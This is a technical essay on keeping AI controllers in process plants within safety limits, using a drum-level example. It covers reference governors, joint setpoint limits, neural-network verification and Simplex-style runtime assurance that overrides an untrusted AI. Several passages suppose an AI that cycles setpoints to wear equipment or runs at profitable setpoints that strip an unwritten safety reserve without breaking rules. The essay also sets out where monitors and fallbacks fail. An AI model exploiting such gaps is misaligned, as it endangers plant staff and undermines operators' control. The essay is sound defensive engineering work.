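A finite check is enough to establish that a limit will hold for ever. If the loop is stable and its final resting value is slightly inside the limit, no new violation can appear after a certain number of steps. Ayubirad, Akbar and Ossareh (2025), in *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems*, credit the proof to Gilbert and Tan in 1991. An engineer can work out the resulting inequalities in advance, so the governor only has to do some arithmetic. Garone and colleagues cite a fuel-cell governor that ran on a production microcontroller in 1.3 milliseconds and used 4 kB of memory, so a plant controller should be able to run one easily.

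Bounded disturbances require a margin. The engineer calculates how far they could push the level and subtracts that from the limit. For the drum this is the 0.26 m from the inflow, so the predicted level has to stay below 2.74 m. (A more exact governor would subtract less for the first few minutes, before the inflow has had time to do its worst.)

Now suppose the drum level is steady at 1.2 m and the AI requests 2.6 m. The governor immediately raises the setpoint to 2.38 m, 85% of the requested change, because the overshoot from that step peaks at exactly 2.74 m. It holds the setpoint there until the level peaks, then raises it to 2.6 m over the next two minutes while the level stays at its limit. The whole change takes about 7 minutes, compared with 28 under the rate limit. The level first reaches 2.6 m after 3.3 minutes, less than a minute later than it would without protection.

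### What governors cost and where they have worked

Ayubirad and colleagues compared a governor with a simple filter in a simulated electrolyser, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. A PI controller was set to hold the hydrogen pressure at 3.5 bar, within a permitted range of 2.5 to 4.5 bar, but the pressure left that range when the power supply jumped between 3 and 14 kW. The usual remedy is a low-pass filter, which smooths every change in power. The filter needed a time constant of 14.5 seconds to keep the pressure in range during the largest jump.

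The governor adjusted the power command instead, using 190 inequalities worked out in advance. For the large jumps, it followed the available power with 59% less error than the filter, and the electrolyser made 4.7% more hydrogen. For a series of small jumps, the governor left the command unchanged, while the filter delayed every one. Like the filter, a rate limit on the drum delays small changes even when they need no adjustment.

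During the jump from 3 to 14 kW, the governor let the pressure slightly exceed its limit for a few samples of a tenth of a second each. This happened because the governor predicted the pressure with a linear model, and the simulated electrolyser was nonlinear. A real electrolyser would differ from the model in more ways than the simulated one. An engineer can treat the difference as another disturbance and widen the margin, though Garone and colleagues warn that this can be conservative.

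An inaccurate model can also make a governor stop working. If the real state drifts to a point where no setpoint is safe according to the model, the governor usually keeps sending the previous one. Garone and colleagues call this "hang up" when it persists. On the drum, the AI system would keep requesting a lower level while the setpoint stayed frozen. An alarm that triggers when $\kappa$ stays at 0 for a long time would reveal the problem.

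Some newer methods build the safe set from recorded data instead of a hand-built model. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) reviews such methods, and each guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Ossareh's 2023 method, for example, assumes noise-free records, which no plant has. For a simple loop such as the drum's, a measured cross-section and a printout of the controller settings are probably a better basis for the safe set than a learned model.

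There is little evidence on governors from process plants. The survey by Garone and colleagues devotes pages to cars and aircraft but only lists chemical process control among other applications, with a single reference. Plant staff know the clamp and the rate limit much better, and 28 minutes may be acceptable for a slow variable. A governor is worth the extra engineering when the AI's value depends on moving quickly or on working close to a limit.

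None of these methods ensures that the AI behaves well. The proofs treat setpoint requests as coming from outside the plant, but a real AI system chooses each setpoint after seeing the effect of the last, which creates another feedback loop around the governor. Garone and colleagues note that the properties of this larger loop remain to be studied. The level limit still holds, because the guarantee covers any sequence of requests. But the AI could keep the level cycling inside its limits indefinitely, wearing the valve and disturbing the next unit.

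### What the guarantee assumes about the loop

All these results assume the level loop works as described. The table shows what happens to the drum when one assumption fails while the AI stays within its clamp and rate limit.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Effect on the drum |
|---|---|---|
| The loop is in automatic or a cascade mode | Someone leaves it in manual at 2.6 m, and the inflow rises to 2.2 m³/min | The SIS trips after 4 minutes |
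| The tuning is as documented | Someone halves the gain to 0.5 | The bound rises from 2.99 to 3.37 m |
| The valve can deliver the outflow | Deposits limit it to 2.1 m³/min, and the inflow rises to 2.2 | From 2.6 m, the SIS trips after 8 minutes |
| The sensor is correct | It reads 0.1 m low | The bound on the true level rises to 3.09 m |
| The inflow stays in its normal range | It jumps to 3.5 m³/min | From 2.6 m, the level would peak at 3.42 m |

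The mode is the easiest to check, because the block reports it. The control system can refuse the AI's requests, and raise an alarm, whenever the loop is in manual. Bypass needs a separate check. According to NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)*, a PID block in bypass performs no PID control and sends its setpoint, as a percentage of scale, straight to the output. An AI that changes the setpoint is then actuating directly. If the drum's level scale runs from 0 to 4 m, a setpoint of 1.2 m becomes an output of 30%, which gives an outflow of 1.2 m³/min. The level climbs by 0.4 m a minute, although the AI requested a low level.

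Tuning is more of an organisational problem. An engineer may change the gain years later to calm a noisy valve, without knowing that a safety argument depended on the old value. Halving the gain makes this loop oscillate more, although it seems like a cautious change. Plant staff should treat the gain and integral time as part of the safety argument and repeat the calculation when either changes.

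This also rules out a simple guarantee for AI systems that adjust the tuning, as the learning agent does in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) explains that holding the previous setpoint is provably safe for a fixed prediction model, because it continues a path the governor has already checked. That check no longer applies if the loop's behaviour has since changed. The owner would have to prove the bound for every permitted combination of gains, and for switching between them.

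In the drum, the rate limit makes it possible to prove that a healthy valve will not saturate. Under the stated limits, the outflow stays between about 1.5 and 2.5 m³/min, well within the valve's range of 0 to 4. The proof does not cover a partly blocked outlet, but the control system can detect one by comparing the commanded flow with the measured flow. A wrong level reading is harder to detect without a second sensor, because the controller and the governor may both use the same one.

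The last row of the table shows how the AI can make the plant less safe without breaking any rule. With the setpoint at 1.5 m, a jump in inflow to 3.5 m³/min would raise the level to 2.32 m before the loop brought it back down, but with the setpoint at 2.6 m, the same jump would trip the plant. The loop can absorb this fault only from setpoints below about 2.18 m. Operators who used to run the drum at 1.5 m had a safety reserve, though they may never have written it down, and an AI that finds it profitable to run at 2.6 m removes that reserve. If the owner wants to keep it, the clamp has to hold the setpoint low enough to preserve it.

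An AI system with setpoint authority cannot cause most of the failures in the table, because it has no access to the mode, the gains, the valve or the sensor unless somebody grants it. The assumptions fail for ordinary reasons, at rates that plants have long experience managing. This is an advantage over having to make assumptions about the inside of a neural network.

### Safe setpoints that are unsafe together

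Most AI supervisors would control several setpoints, and separate limits on each do not make every combination safe. In the electrolyser, for example, a thin diaphragm separates the hydrogen from the oxygen, and a little hydrogen always leaks through into the oxygen. More hydrogen leaks at high pressure, and at low load the electrolyser makes less oxygen to dilute it. The fraction of hydrogen in the oxygen is therefore roughly proportional to the pressure divided by the load, and at about 4% the mixture can burn.

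In an example unit with invented but plausible figures, the fraction is 0.4% at 10 bar and full load. The owner wants to keep the fraction below 2% and lets an AI system choose any pressure from 10 to 30 bar and any load from 25 to 100%.

| | Full load | 25% load |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bar | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 30 bar | 1.2% | 4.8% |

High pressure and low load together produce a flammable gas, even though high pressure is safe at full load and low load is safe at 10 bar. An engineer who tested each setpoint separately would therefore approve both ranges. Ayubirad and colleagues describe managing the diffusion that causes this as critical at low load, but they leave it to future work, and their governor limits only the pressure.

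Separate clamps can solve the problem only by making the worst combination of pressure and load safe. Here that means limiting the pressure to 12.5 bar at every load, which rules out most of the pressure range. A joint limit rules out far less. If the control system keeps the pressure in bar at or below half the load in per cent, the AI can still use 30 bar whenever the load is at least 60%.

The limit has to apply to the measured pressure as well as to the setpoints, because pressure changes more slowly than load. Suppose the AI moves the unit from 30 bar at full load to 10 bar at 25% load. Both operating points are safe, but the load can drop within seconds while the pressure may take minutes to follow, leaving the unit close to 30 bar at 25% load in the meantime. The control system has to lower the pressure first and let the load follow. Rate limits on the individual setpoints ensure this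 order only if someone has chosen them to do so.

A reference governor can include the joint limit among its constraints and check the plant's path to the new setpoints as well as its final state. The simplest version applies one $\kappa$ to all the setpoints, so a dangerous request for one holds back the others too. Garone and colleagues describe versions that give each setpoint its own $\kappa$, or that search for the safe combination closest to the request. These versions respond faster but need more computation.

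The problem gets harder if separate AI systems hold the setpoints, for instance one from the electrolyser supplier and one from the compressor supplier. Their governors can change one setpoint at a time, or change them all at once, with each governor allowing for the worst-case changes by the others. Garone and colleagues report that simultaneous changes work well far from the limits but badly near them. Either method can also get stuck at a combination of setpoints that is safe but worse than necessary, because no system can improve it alone.

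A governor can enforce a joint limit only if someone has written it down. A unit with 100 setpoints has 4,950 pairs, and some hazards involve three or more variables. Plant designers know the important combinations, and operators have learned to avoid others without listing them. An AI system that optimizes for profit hasn't learned to avoid these and may try combinations that no operator has used. The practical answer is to start with a few setpoints whose interactions the engineers understand, and to repeat the hazard study before adding each new one.

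## Direct actuation: what must be specified when the AI moves the valve

Direct actuation lets the AI system set the drum's outflow $u$ without the level loop. The setpoint guarantees no longer hold, because they were all properties of that loop. An owner needs a good reason to remove the loop, and then has to specify everything it used to do.

### Reasons to remove the loop

*Towards Self-Driving Processes* (Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues, 2019) made an early case for direct actuation. Most industrial controllers are linear and do not adapt, so their performance declines as the process drifts or its setpoints change. Model-based controllers such as MPC can be updated, but fitting a new model can take two weeks or more, and engineers usually have to disturb the plant deliberately to see how it responds. A unit with several valves needs a model for every combination of input and output.

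A second reason for direct actuation is that valves can interact strongly. A PID loop moves one valve in response to one measurement, but adding heat at the bottom of a distillation column also changes the composition at the top, so two loops can work against each other. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (Braniff and Tian, 2025) argues that an AI system that only supervises PID loops inherits this limitation. ENEOS Materials in Japan gave an AI control of the valves on a distillation column that operators had been running by hand because the existing automatic controls could not run it.

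In some processes, the effect of a control action also reverses. Bloor and colleagues simulated a reactor in which the desired product forms and then breaks down, so heating raises its concentration to a peak and then lowers it. A PID controller with a fixed gain adds heat whenever the concentration is below its setpoint. Past the peak, the added heat lowers the concentration further, and their fixed-gain PID controller became unstable there.

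Finally, changing the level through the loop is slower. An AI with direct actuation could raise the drum level from 1.2 to 2.6 m in 84 seconds by shutting the outlet. The same change takes about 7 minutes through a reference governor and 28 under the rate limit. However, the downstream unit would receive nothing while the outlet was shut, so the owner may not want the extra speed.

Experienced practitioners doubt that these gains justify replacing the loops. In *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, Badgwell and Bartusiak conclude that deep reinforcement learning is unlikely to replace PID or MPC. They see more promise in using it to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets and manage plant-wide disturbances such as changes in the weather.

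### What the regulatory loop did unnoticed

Badgwell and Bartusiak propose that any industrial control technology must be intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable (stable when the plant matches its model) and flexible. A PI block already meets the two that engineers can state mathematically, stability and freedom from offset. It also does several other jobs that rarely appear in a specification. With direct actuation, someone has to assign each job to the AI or to the code around it.

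| Duty | How the level loop does it | What the owner must now require |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | An engineer chose a suitable gain | A limit on how steeply the AI's output responds to the level |
| Disturbance rejection | The outflow rises as soon as the level does | A prompt response, including to disturbances absent from training |
| No permanent offset | Integral action | Some memory of past errors |
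| No windup | The valve's actual position limits the running sum | The actual valve position as an input |
| Gentle valve movement | Moderate tuning and output limits | A limit on the size and frequency of moves |
| Failed sensors | The block leaves automatic mode when a reading arrives marked as bad | A defined action for missing, frozen or implausible readings |
| Fixed cycle time | The plant controller runs the block on a schedule | A deadline for each output, and an action if the AI misses it |

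Whether the level settles depends on how often the AI acts. Near the resting point, a neural network that reads only the level acts like a proportional controller whose gain is the slope of the network's output against the level. If the slope is $k$ and the AI acts every 15 seconds, each cycle multiplies the level's deviation by $1 - 0.125k$, so the level settles only if $k$ is between 0 and 16 m³/min per metre. With a five-minute cycle, the upper limit falls to 0.8, which is less than the PI controller's gain of 1.

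A network of this kind also leaves an offset. If its slope is 1 and the inflow rises permanently by 0.2 m³/min, the level stays 0.2 m too high. Adding the running sum of past errors to its inputs can remove the offset but brings back the risk of windup.

The design must handle sensor failure explicitly because a neural network returns a number for any input. If the level sensor fails and sends zero, the network may respond as it would to an empty drum and shut the outlet. Training will not prevent this unless it included the fault, so it is safer to check the readings in ordinary code before they reach the network.

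### A valve limit that depends on the level

Fixed limits can make the setpoint safe, but the permitted outflow has to depend on the level, because zero outflow is harmless at a level of 1.5 m and dangerous at 2.9 m.

Suppose the AI sets the outflow every 15 seconds, so the cycle time $T$ is 0.25 minutes, and the valve responds at once and then holds its position. In normal operation the inflow is at most 2.2 m³/min. The level at the end of the cycle is therefore at most $h + T(2.2 - u)/2$, where the 2 is the drum's cross-section. Requiring this to be no more than 3.0 m gives

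$$u \ge 2.2 - \frac{2(3.0 - h)}{T}.$$

At 2.6 m the right-hand side is −1.0, so the AI may choose any outflow, including none. The condition starts to matter at about 2.73 m. At 2.9 m the AI must pass at least 1.4 m³/min, and at 3.0 m it must pass the full 2.2. (The SIS trips at exactly 3.0 m, so a real specification would use a slightly lower figure.)

The AI must also be able to meet the condition in every later cycle. If it meets the condition now, the next level is at most 3.0 m. At any such level, the required outflow is at most 2.2 m³/min and the valve can pass 4 m³/min, so a permitted choice always exists. Levels up to 3.0 m therefore form an invariant set for any controller that obeys the condition. This argument would fail if deposits limited the valve to 2.1 m³/min, because no available outflow would be large enough at levels just below 3.0 m.

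Conditions that can each be met separately can still conflict. If the owner also wants to keep the level above 0.5 m, the AI must obey $u \le 1.8 + 2(h - 0.5)/T$, where 1.8 is the lowest normal inflow. With a 15-second cycle, a wide range of outflows satisfies both conditions. If the cycle were longer than 12.5 minutes, no outflow could satisfy both. A unit with many valves and limits needs the same check for all its conditions together, which is much harder.

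The condition also works only if the AI's commands arrive on time. Suppose the level is 2.9 m and the AI passes the minimum of 1.4 m³/min. With the highest normal inflow, the level reaches 3.0 m just as the next command is due. If that command comes 15 seconds late, the level reaches 3.1 m. An owner could allow for slow calculations by using a longer $T$, but this would restrict the AI's choice of flows. With a five-minute cycle, it would have to pass at least 1.6 m³/min even at a level of 1.5 m.

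Direct actuation has one clear advantage here. The owner can write the condition for an inflow of 3.5 m³/min, the most the inlet valve could pass, by replacing 2.2 with 3.5. The AI can still choose any outflow at levels up to 2.56 m, and the drum survives an upstream fault from any permitted level. The PI loop could absorb the same fault only from setpoints below about 2.18 m, because it responds in proportion to the error, regardless of how close the level is to the trip.

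However, the condition covers only overfilling. With the level at 1.5 m, an AI could switch the outflow between 0 and 4 m³/min every 15 seconds without violating the condition. Under the setpoint limits, the outflow stayed between about 1.5 and 2.5 m³/min, which protected the downstream unit without anyone having to specify it. With direct actuation, the owner needs to set a separate limit on valve movement.

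### What valve travel time adds

Real valves take time to move. Suppose the drum's outlet valve takes one minute to travel from shut to fully open, and its flow changes evenly as it moves. If the valve is shut when the level is 2.72 m, the condition above allows the AI to leave it shut for another cycle. By the end of that cycle, the level could be almost 3.0 m. The valve would then need 33 seconds to open far enough to match an inflow of 2.2 m³/min, and the level would rise another 0.3 m in that time.

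The condition therefore has to include the valve's present flow, $p$, as well as the level. While $p$ is below 2.2, the AI must keep

$$h + \frac{(2.2 - p)^2}{16} \le 3.0.$$

The second term is how far the level would still rise if the valve began opening at full speed now. For a shut valve this is 0.30 m, so the valve must start to open by the time the level reaches 2.70 m. Since the AI acts only every 15 seconds, it may leave the valve shut for another cycle only if the level is below about 2.42 m. For a valve that opened instantly, that threshold would be 2.73 m.

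The AI can also satisfy this condition at every later step. If the valve opens at full speed until its outflow matches the highest inflow, the left-hand side cannot increase, so opening the valve is always permitted. But the AI, or the code that checks it, now needs the valve's actual position and speed. A valve that sticks before it moves, or a network delay, would add more terms to the condition.

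### Proving that a neural network obeys the condition

The argument about the drum is already complete, so it remains only to check that the network sets a large enough outflow for every permitted level and every value of its other inputs. Researchers call this *open-loop* verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) compared tools for such checks, for example whether a network still classifies an image correctly when the image contains noise.

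A typical tool takes a range of inputs and calculates a guaranteed range for each neuron in turn, until it has a range for the output. If the output range is too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the inputs into smaller ranges, or treats a neuron's on and off cases separately, and tries again. The number of cases can grow very quickly, but *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that modern tools process them in parallel on graphics chips and can handle large networks.

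The drum is easy to analyze because its invariant set is obvious. For other plants, engineers look for a *barrier certificate*, a function of the plant's state that is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative at the start. If the controller can never make the function positive, the plant never becomes unsafe. For the drum with a slow valve, one such function is the left-hand side of the last condition minus 3.0.

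Finding a certificate for a plant with dozens of interacting variables is difficult, so some researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. They must then verify that network too, which is the subject of *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025).

*Reachability analysis* calculates which states the plant could reach, and does not need a certificate. The software starts with a set of possible states, such as all levels from 1.4 to 1.6 m, and bounds the outflows the network could choose anywhere in that set. It runs those outflows and the worst inflows through a model of the plant to get a set containing every level possible one cycle later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the plant is safe for the period covered.

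These sets are larger than necessary, and the excess can build up from cycle to cycle. Suppose the network acts as a proportional controller with a gain of 1 around 1.5 m. From the starting range above, the true level stays within 0.2 m of 1.5 m and never reaches the trip level. A crude analysis keeps separate ranges for the level and the outflow. It ignores that a high level comes with a high outflow, so it has to allow for the highest level and the lowest outflow together. Its range for the level widens every cycle and includes the trip level after 15 cycles, which is less than four minutes.

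Akinwande and colleagues designed their program, CLIPPER, to track such connections from one step to the next. They tested it on 12 standard problems. The controller meets its specification in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved this for six. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five other tools they compared could prove the remaining two, which involved a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft. The researchers call scalability "the central obstacle".

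Those problems came from an annual friendly competition for neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in continuous time. No tool proved the spacecraft safe. Two proved the quadrotor safe, one in 33 seconds and the other in 58 minutes, and a third could do so only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide as the organisers' original ones.

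The benchmarks involve cars, aircraft, pendulums and similar machines, not process plants, and the longest covers 40 seconds of operation. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs. Network size may not be the main obstacle in process control, since the two reactor controllers that Bloor and colleagues trained had only 48 and 384 hidden neurons. The plant is more of a problem, because a model of a distillation column can have several state variables for each of its dozens of trays, and many of those variables are unmeasured.

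A plant also has to stay safe for months, and at 15 seconds a cycle, verifying even one hour means checking 240 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps are one reason most tools struggled with a benchmark in which the controller balances a pole on a cart. Engineers can avoid this problem by finding a set of states in which every state leads to another in the set. With the proportional controller above, any level from 1.3 to 1.7 m leads to another level in that range, so checking a single cycle over the range proves that a loop starting there stays safe indefinitely.

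The proof also depends on the cycle time. In one benchmark, a network has to swing a pendulum into a given range within half a second. Three tools proved that it succeeds when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which models the network as responding continuously, found that it fails. An engineer who moves a verified network to a faster computer and shortens its cycle therefore has to verify it again, even though faster control is usually better.

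### What retraining does to the proof

A proof about a neural network covers one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies, even if the new network controls the plant better. The owner has to repeat the verification, which may not succeed.

A tool that can verify one network may fail on another of the same size that learned the same task. Sasaki and colleagues compared two such networks, which steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other by a method that trains on whole sets of states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, verified only the second. A failed proof does not mean that a controller is unsafe, but the owner cannot put the new network into service on the same terms as the old one, even if it is better.

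The simplest policy is to freeze the weights while the AI runs and to verify each new version before loading it. This rules out the kind of controller that Spielberg and colleagues proposed, which keeps learning from the plant as it operates. Its weights would change many times before a seven-minute verification finished. Reinforcement learning also normally involves trying random actions to find better ones, and on the drum those actions would be valve movements.

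Alternatively, a separate filter can enforce the condition by correcting the outflow the AI commands during operation. The proof is then about the filter, so it remains valid after any amount of retraining, much like the proofs for setpoint limits.

### Building known structure into the controller

Between a fixed controller and a free neural network there is a middle course, which is to build a well-understood control law into the network. Bloor and colleagues put a PID calculation in the final layer. At each step their network chooses the gains, and the PID layer uses them to calculate how far to move the valve. For a PI controller on the drum, the move would be

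$$\Delta u = K_c\left[\Delta e + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau_I}\,e\right],$$

where $e$ is the level minus its setpoint, $\Delta e$ is its change since the last step and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. This is the *velocity form* of the controller. In the ordinary form, doubling the gain would also double the contribution of the accumulated error and could make the valve jump. The velocity form calculates only the next move, so past errors have no such effect.

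The structure restores several of the loop's functions. The controller responds to the error from the start of training and keeps moving the valve until the error disappears. Bloor and colleagues also limit each gain to a fixed range, but those limits do not guarantee stability. In the simulated reactor, their controller became unstable near the peak, as the fixed PID did, until they retrained it on setpoints from that region. On the drum, any constant positive gain and integral time would be stable if the valve were fast and the controller acted almost continuously. Even then, a network that kept switching between widely different settings could cause growing oscillations in the level.

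Braniff and Tian start from MPC instead. For a linear model, an engineer can solve the MPC problem in advance for every state. The solution divides the possible states into regions and gives a linear formula for the valve in each, which makes it a *piecewise-affine* law. Their network reproduces this law exactly. Its first three layers identify the plant's region, and the last two apply the formula.

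The method then adds trainable layers whose initial weights are arranged in pairs that cancel out, so the layers contribute nothing at first. The controller therefore begins as ordinary linear MPC and needs no random exploration. Training lets it depart from the linear control law where the real process is nonlinear.

On a simulated pendulum, this gave the network a much better start than a conventional learning controller, with an average cost of 271 against 1,587. After 50 rounds of training, the costs were nearly equal, at 26 and 28. The early advantage matters a great deal if the learning takes place on a real plant.

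The guarantees are also strongest before training starts, when MPC theory proves stability for the linear model and the original weights. Once training begins, Braniff and Tian claim only "heuristic confidence" that the controller will not become worse than linear MPC. They keep each update small, but many small updates can add up to a large change.

A designer can preserve a guarantee by freezing the part of the network that provides it. For the drum with a fast valve, the final layer could output the larger of two values: the outflow chosen by the earlier layers and the minimum required by the level condition. Common types of neural network can compute this maximum exactly. Engineers could then retrain the earlier layers without affecting the proof that the drum won't overfill, though they would still have to check that the controller was stable and moved the valve gently.

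### The two arrangements compared

The table compares what an engineer must prove about the drum under each arrangement. The direct-actuation column assumes that no filter or frozen layer enforces the condition.

| | Setpoint authority | Direct actuation |
|---|---|---|
| Model needed | The drum and its level controller | The drum, the valve and the neural network |
| Specification | Fixed limits on the setpoint and its rate of change | A minimum outflow that depends on the level and valve position, plus the other duties of the loop |
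| Time scale | Setpoint changes over 8 to 20 minutes; a late command does little harm | A new outflow every 15 seconds, with a deadline |
| Assumptions | The loop is in automatic with its documented tuning; valve and sensor work; inflow stays in range | Valve and sensor work; valve speed is known; inflow stays in range; every command arrives on time |
| Event that forces re-verification | A change to the controller's tuning or structure, the setpoint limits or the drum | Any retraining, or a change to the network's inputs, the cycle time, the valve or the drum |

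## Fallback controllers and runtime assurance

Retraining a neural network voids any earlier proof about it, so an owner who wants to keep improving the AI needs a guarantee that does not depend on its weights. *Runtime assurance* provides this through trusted code that checks the AI's commands while the plant runs and overrides them before the plant can cross a safety limit. Engineers then have to prove properties of the trusted code and the plant, but not of the AI.

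The same arrangement can protect against a human controller's failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only a forecast of the aircraft's path and a manoeuvre that would still prevent a crash; it did not have to determine why the pilot had stopped flying.

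### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the *Simplex architecture*. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a paper that Lui Sha published in 2001, and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts. The *untrusted controller*, here the AI, normally runs the plant. The *baseline controller* is simpler and probably less profitable, but engineers have proved that it is safe. The *decision module* chooses between them in every control cycle:

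1. The AI reads the state of the plant and proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where the plant could be one step later if it let the command through.
3. If the baseline controller could still keep the plant safe from every one of those states, the command goes to the valve.
4. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over.

The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while the baseline can still keep the plant within limits, so checking only the next state is not enough. If the drum's level is 2.95 m and the outlet is shut, the level is still below the trip, but it will reach the trip in about three seconds and the valve cannot open in time.

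The states from which it can succeed form the *recoverable region*, $R$. This region contains no unsafe state, and it is invariant under the baseline controller. If $f(x, u, w)$ is the state that follows state $x$ under command $u$ and disturbance $w$, the AI's command passes only if

$$f(x, u, w) \in R \quad \text{for every permitted } w.$$

A command that passes this test keeps the plant in $R$, and when a command fails, the baseline controller keeps the plant there. This proves safety, because a plant that starts in $R$ stays there whatever the AI proposes.

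*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to carry out the test. The simplest is to shrink $R$ by the furthest the plant could move in one step, and to switch to the baseline whenever the state is outside the smaller region. This needs only a comparison of numbers, but it also overrides harmless commands because it ignores what the AI proposed. If the plant model has no uncertainty, the decision module can instead simulate one step with the proposed command. If the model is uncertain, the module can calculate every possible next state and check that all are in $R$.

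The owner has to prove that the baseline controller keeps the plant in $R$ and that the decision module never passes a command that could take the plant out of $R$. When the plant and its limits are linear, engineers can derive both components by solving a standard optimisation problem. For nonlinear plants, there is no direct method for deriving them, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (CPS are cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment).

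### When the fallback must take over the drum

Suppose an AI with direct actuation shuts the drum's outlet while the inflow is 2.2 m³/min, the top of its normal range. The level rises at 2.2/2 = 1.1 m/min. The fallback is to drive the valve fully open. Suppose also that detection and valve travel take 12 seconds, or 0.2 minutes, and that nothing leaves the drum in that time, which is the cautious assumption. The level rises by 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.22 m before the fallback has any effect, so the latest safe takeover is at

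$$3.0 - 0.22 = 2.78 \text{ m}.$$

After that, the valve passes 4 m³/min and the level falls at (4 − 2.2)/2 = 0.9 m/min. As before, a real threshold would be slightly lower.

The result is sensitive to the details of the plant:

| Situation | Latest takeover level |
|---|---|
| Continuous checking, 12-second delay | 2.78 m |
| The same, but an upstream fault raises the inflow to 3.5 m³/min | 2.65 m |
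| Checking only once in each 15-second AI cycle, then a 12-second delay | 2.50 m |
| Instant detection, but a valve that takes a minute to open fully | 2.70 m |

The third row shows the effect of the "one more untrusted step" in the Simplex rule. A shut outlet adds 0.275 m in 15 seconds, and the decision module has to allow for that as well as for the delay.

All four thresholds also assume a correct level reading. If the sensor reads 0.1 m low, a takeover at an indicated 2.78 m happens at a true level of 2.88 m, and the drum reaches 3.10 m. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that readings are plausible and that each component still sends its regular "heartbeat" signal. Neither check would catch a small, steady error. This is one reason a monitor in the ordinary control system may receive no credit as a safety layer.

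### Bumpless transfer as a hazard

Driving the valve open is crude, and plant staff may prefer to bring back the PI level controller that the AI replaced. They would usually do this with a bumpless transfer, in which the controller starts from the last outflow and takes the current level as its setpoint. In this case the last outflow and the error are both zero, so the controller begins by keeping the outlet shut.

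Let $x$ be the rise in level since the takeover. With the drum's gain of 1 and integral time of 2 minutes, the controller and the mass balance are

$$u = x + \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^t x\,ds, \qquad 2\dot x = 2.2 - u.$$

Differentiating the mass balance and substituting for $u$ gives

$$2\ddot x + \dot x + 0.5\,x = 0, \qquad x(0) = 0, \quad \dot x(0) = 1.1.$$

This is the damped oscillator from the analysis of setpoint limits, except that it now starts with an upward speed of 1.1 m/min. The solution is

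$$x(t) = \frac{1.1}{0.433}\,e^{-0.25t}\sin(0.433t),$$

which peaks after 2.42 minutes at 1.20 m.

A bumpless handover at 2.78 m would therefore let the level rise to 3.98 m, 2 cm below the top of the drum, if the SIS did not trip after about 13 seconds. To avoid the trip, the handover would have to happen at 1.80 m or lower. If the same 12 seconds pass before the controller acts, that limit drops to 1.58 m, barely above the normal operating level.

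Restoring the normal setpoint of 1.5 m is not enough if the controller still starts from zero outflow, because the level then climbs another 0.78 m and peaks at 3.56 m. The starting outflow matters more. If the controller also starts from its design outflow of 2.0 m³/min, its first output at a level of 2.78 m is 2.0 + 1.28 = 3.28 m³/min, and the level starts to fall as soon as the valve delivers that flow.

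Bumpless transfer suits planned handovers, when the old controller's last output was sensible. After an override, that output is probably the fault, so the baseline controller should start from a value that did not come from the AI. The downstream unit then has to handle a jump in flow from zero to 3.28 m³/min. Engineers should also check whether the PI block's setpoint is configured to follow the measured level while another source moves the valve. That option is convenient in normal operation, but it creates the conditions for the 1.20 m rise.

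### Checking a backup plan while the plant runs

The drum's baseline controller is easy to analyse, but on a harder unit the best available fallback may be an MPC or another neural network that nobody can verify in advance. Mehmood and colleagues' *Black-Box Simplex* allows for this by verifying each plan the baseline proposes instead of the baseline itself. The baseline receives the AI's command and proposes a sequence that starts with that command and continues with others meant to bring the plant to safety. The decision module simulates the sequence or, if the plant's behaviour is uncertain, calculates every state the sequence could lead to. If the plant would stay safe permanently, the module sends the AI's command and stores the sequence as its new backup plan. If the check fails or does not finish in time, the module sends the next command from the plan it had already stored.

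The safety theorem holds even if both controllers are wrong, provided that the decision module starts with a safe sequence and never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every new sequence would also meet these conditions, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the AI keeps control throughout. It requires that the AI's commands always leave a way to safety, that the baseline finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and that the module accepts every safe plan. In one of their simulations, neural networks flying F-16s caused a collision when unchecked, but kept 15 aircraft 1,500 feet apart with the decision module in place.

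The effort the owner saves on verifying the baseline goes into a plant model that is accurate enough to trust at run time and fast enough to finish within a control cycle. The definition of "permanently safe" is also a problem for the drum. The basic version repeats the last command in the sequence for ever. That is fine for a car that has pulled over and stopped, but not for the drum, where the inflow varies and any constant outflow eventually lets the level drift to the top or the bottom.

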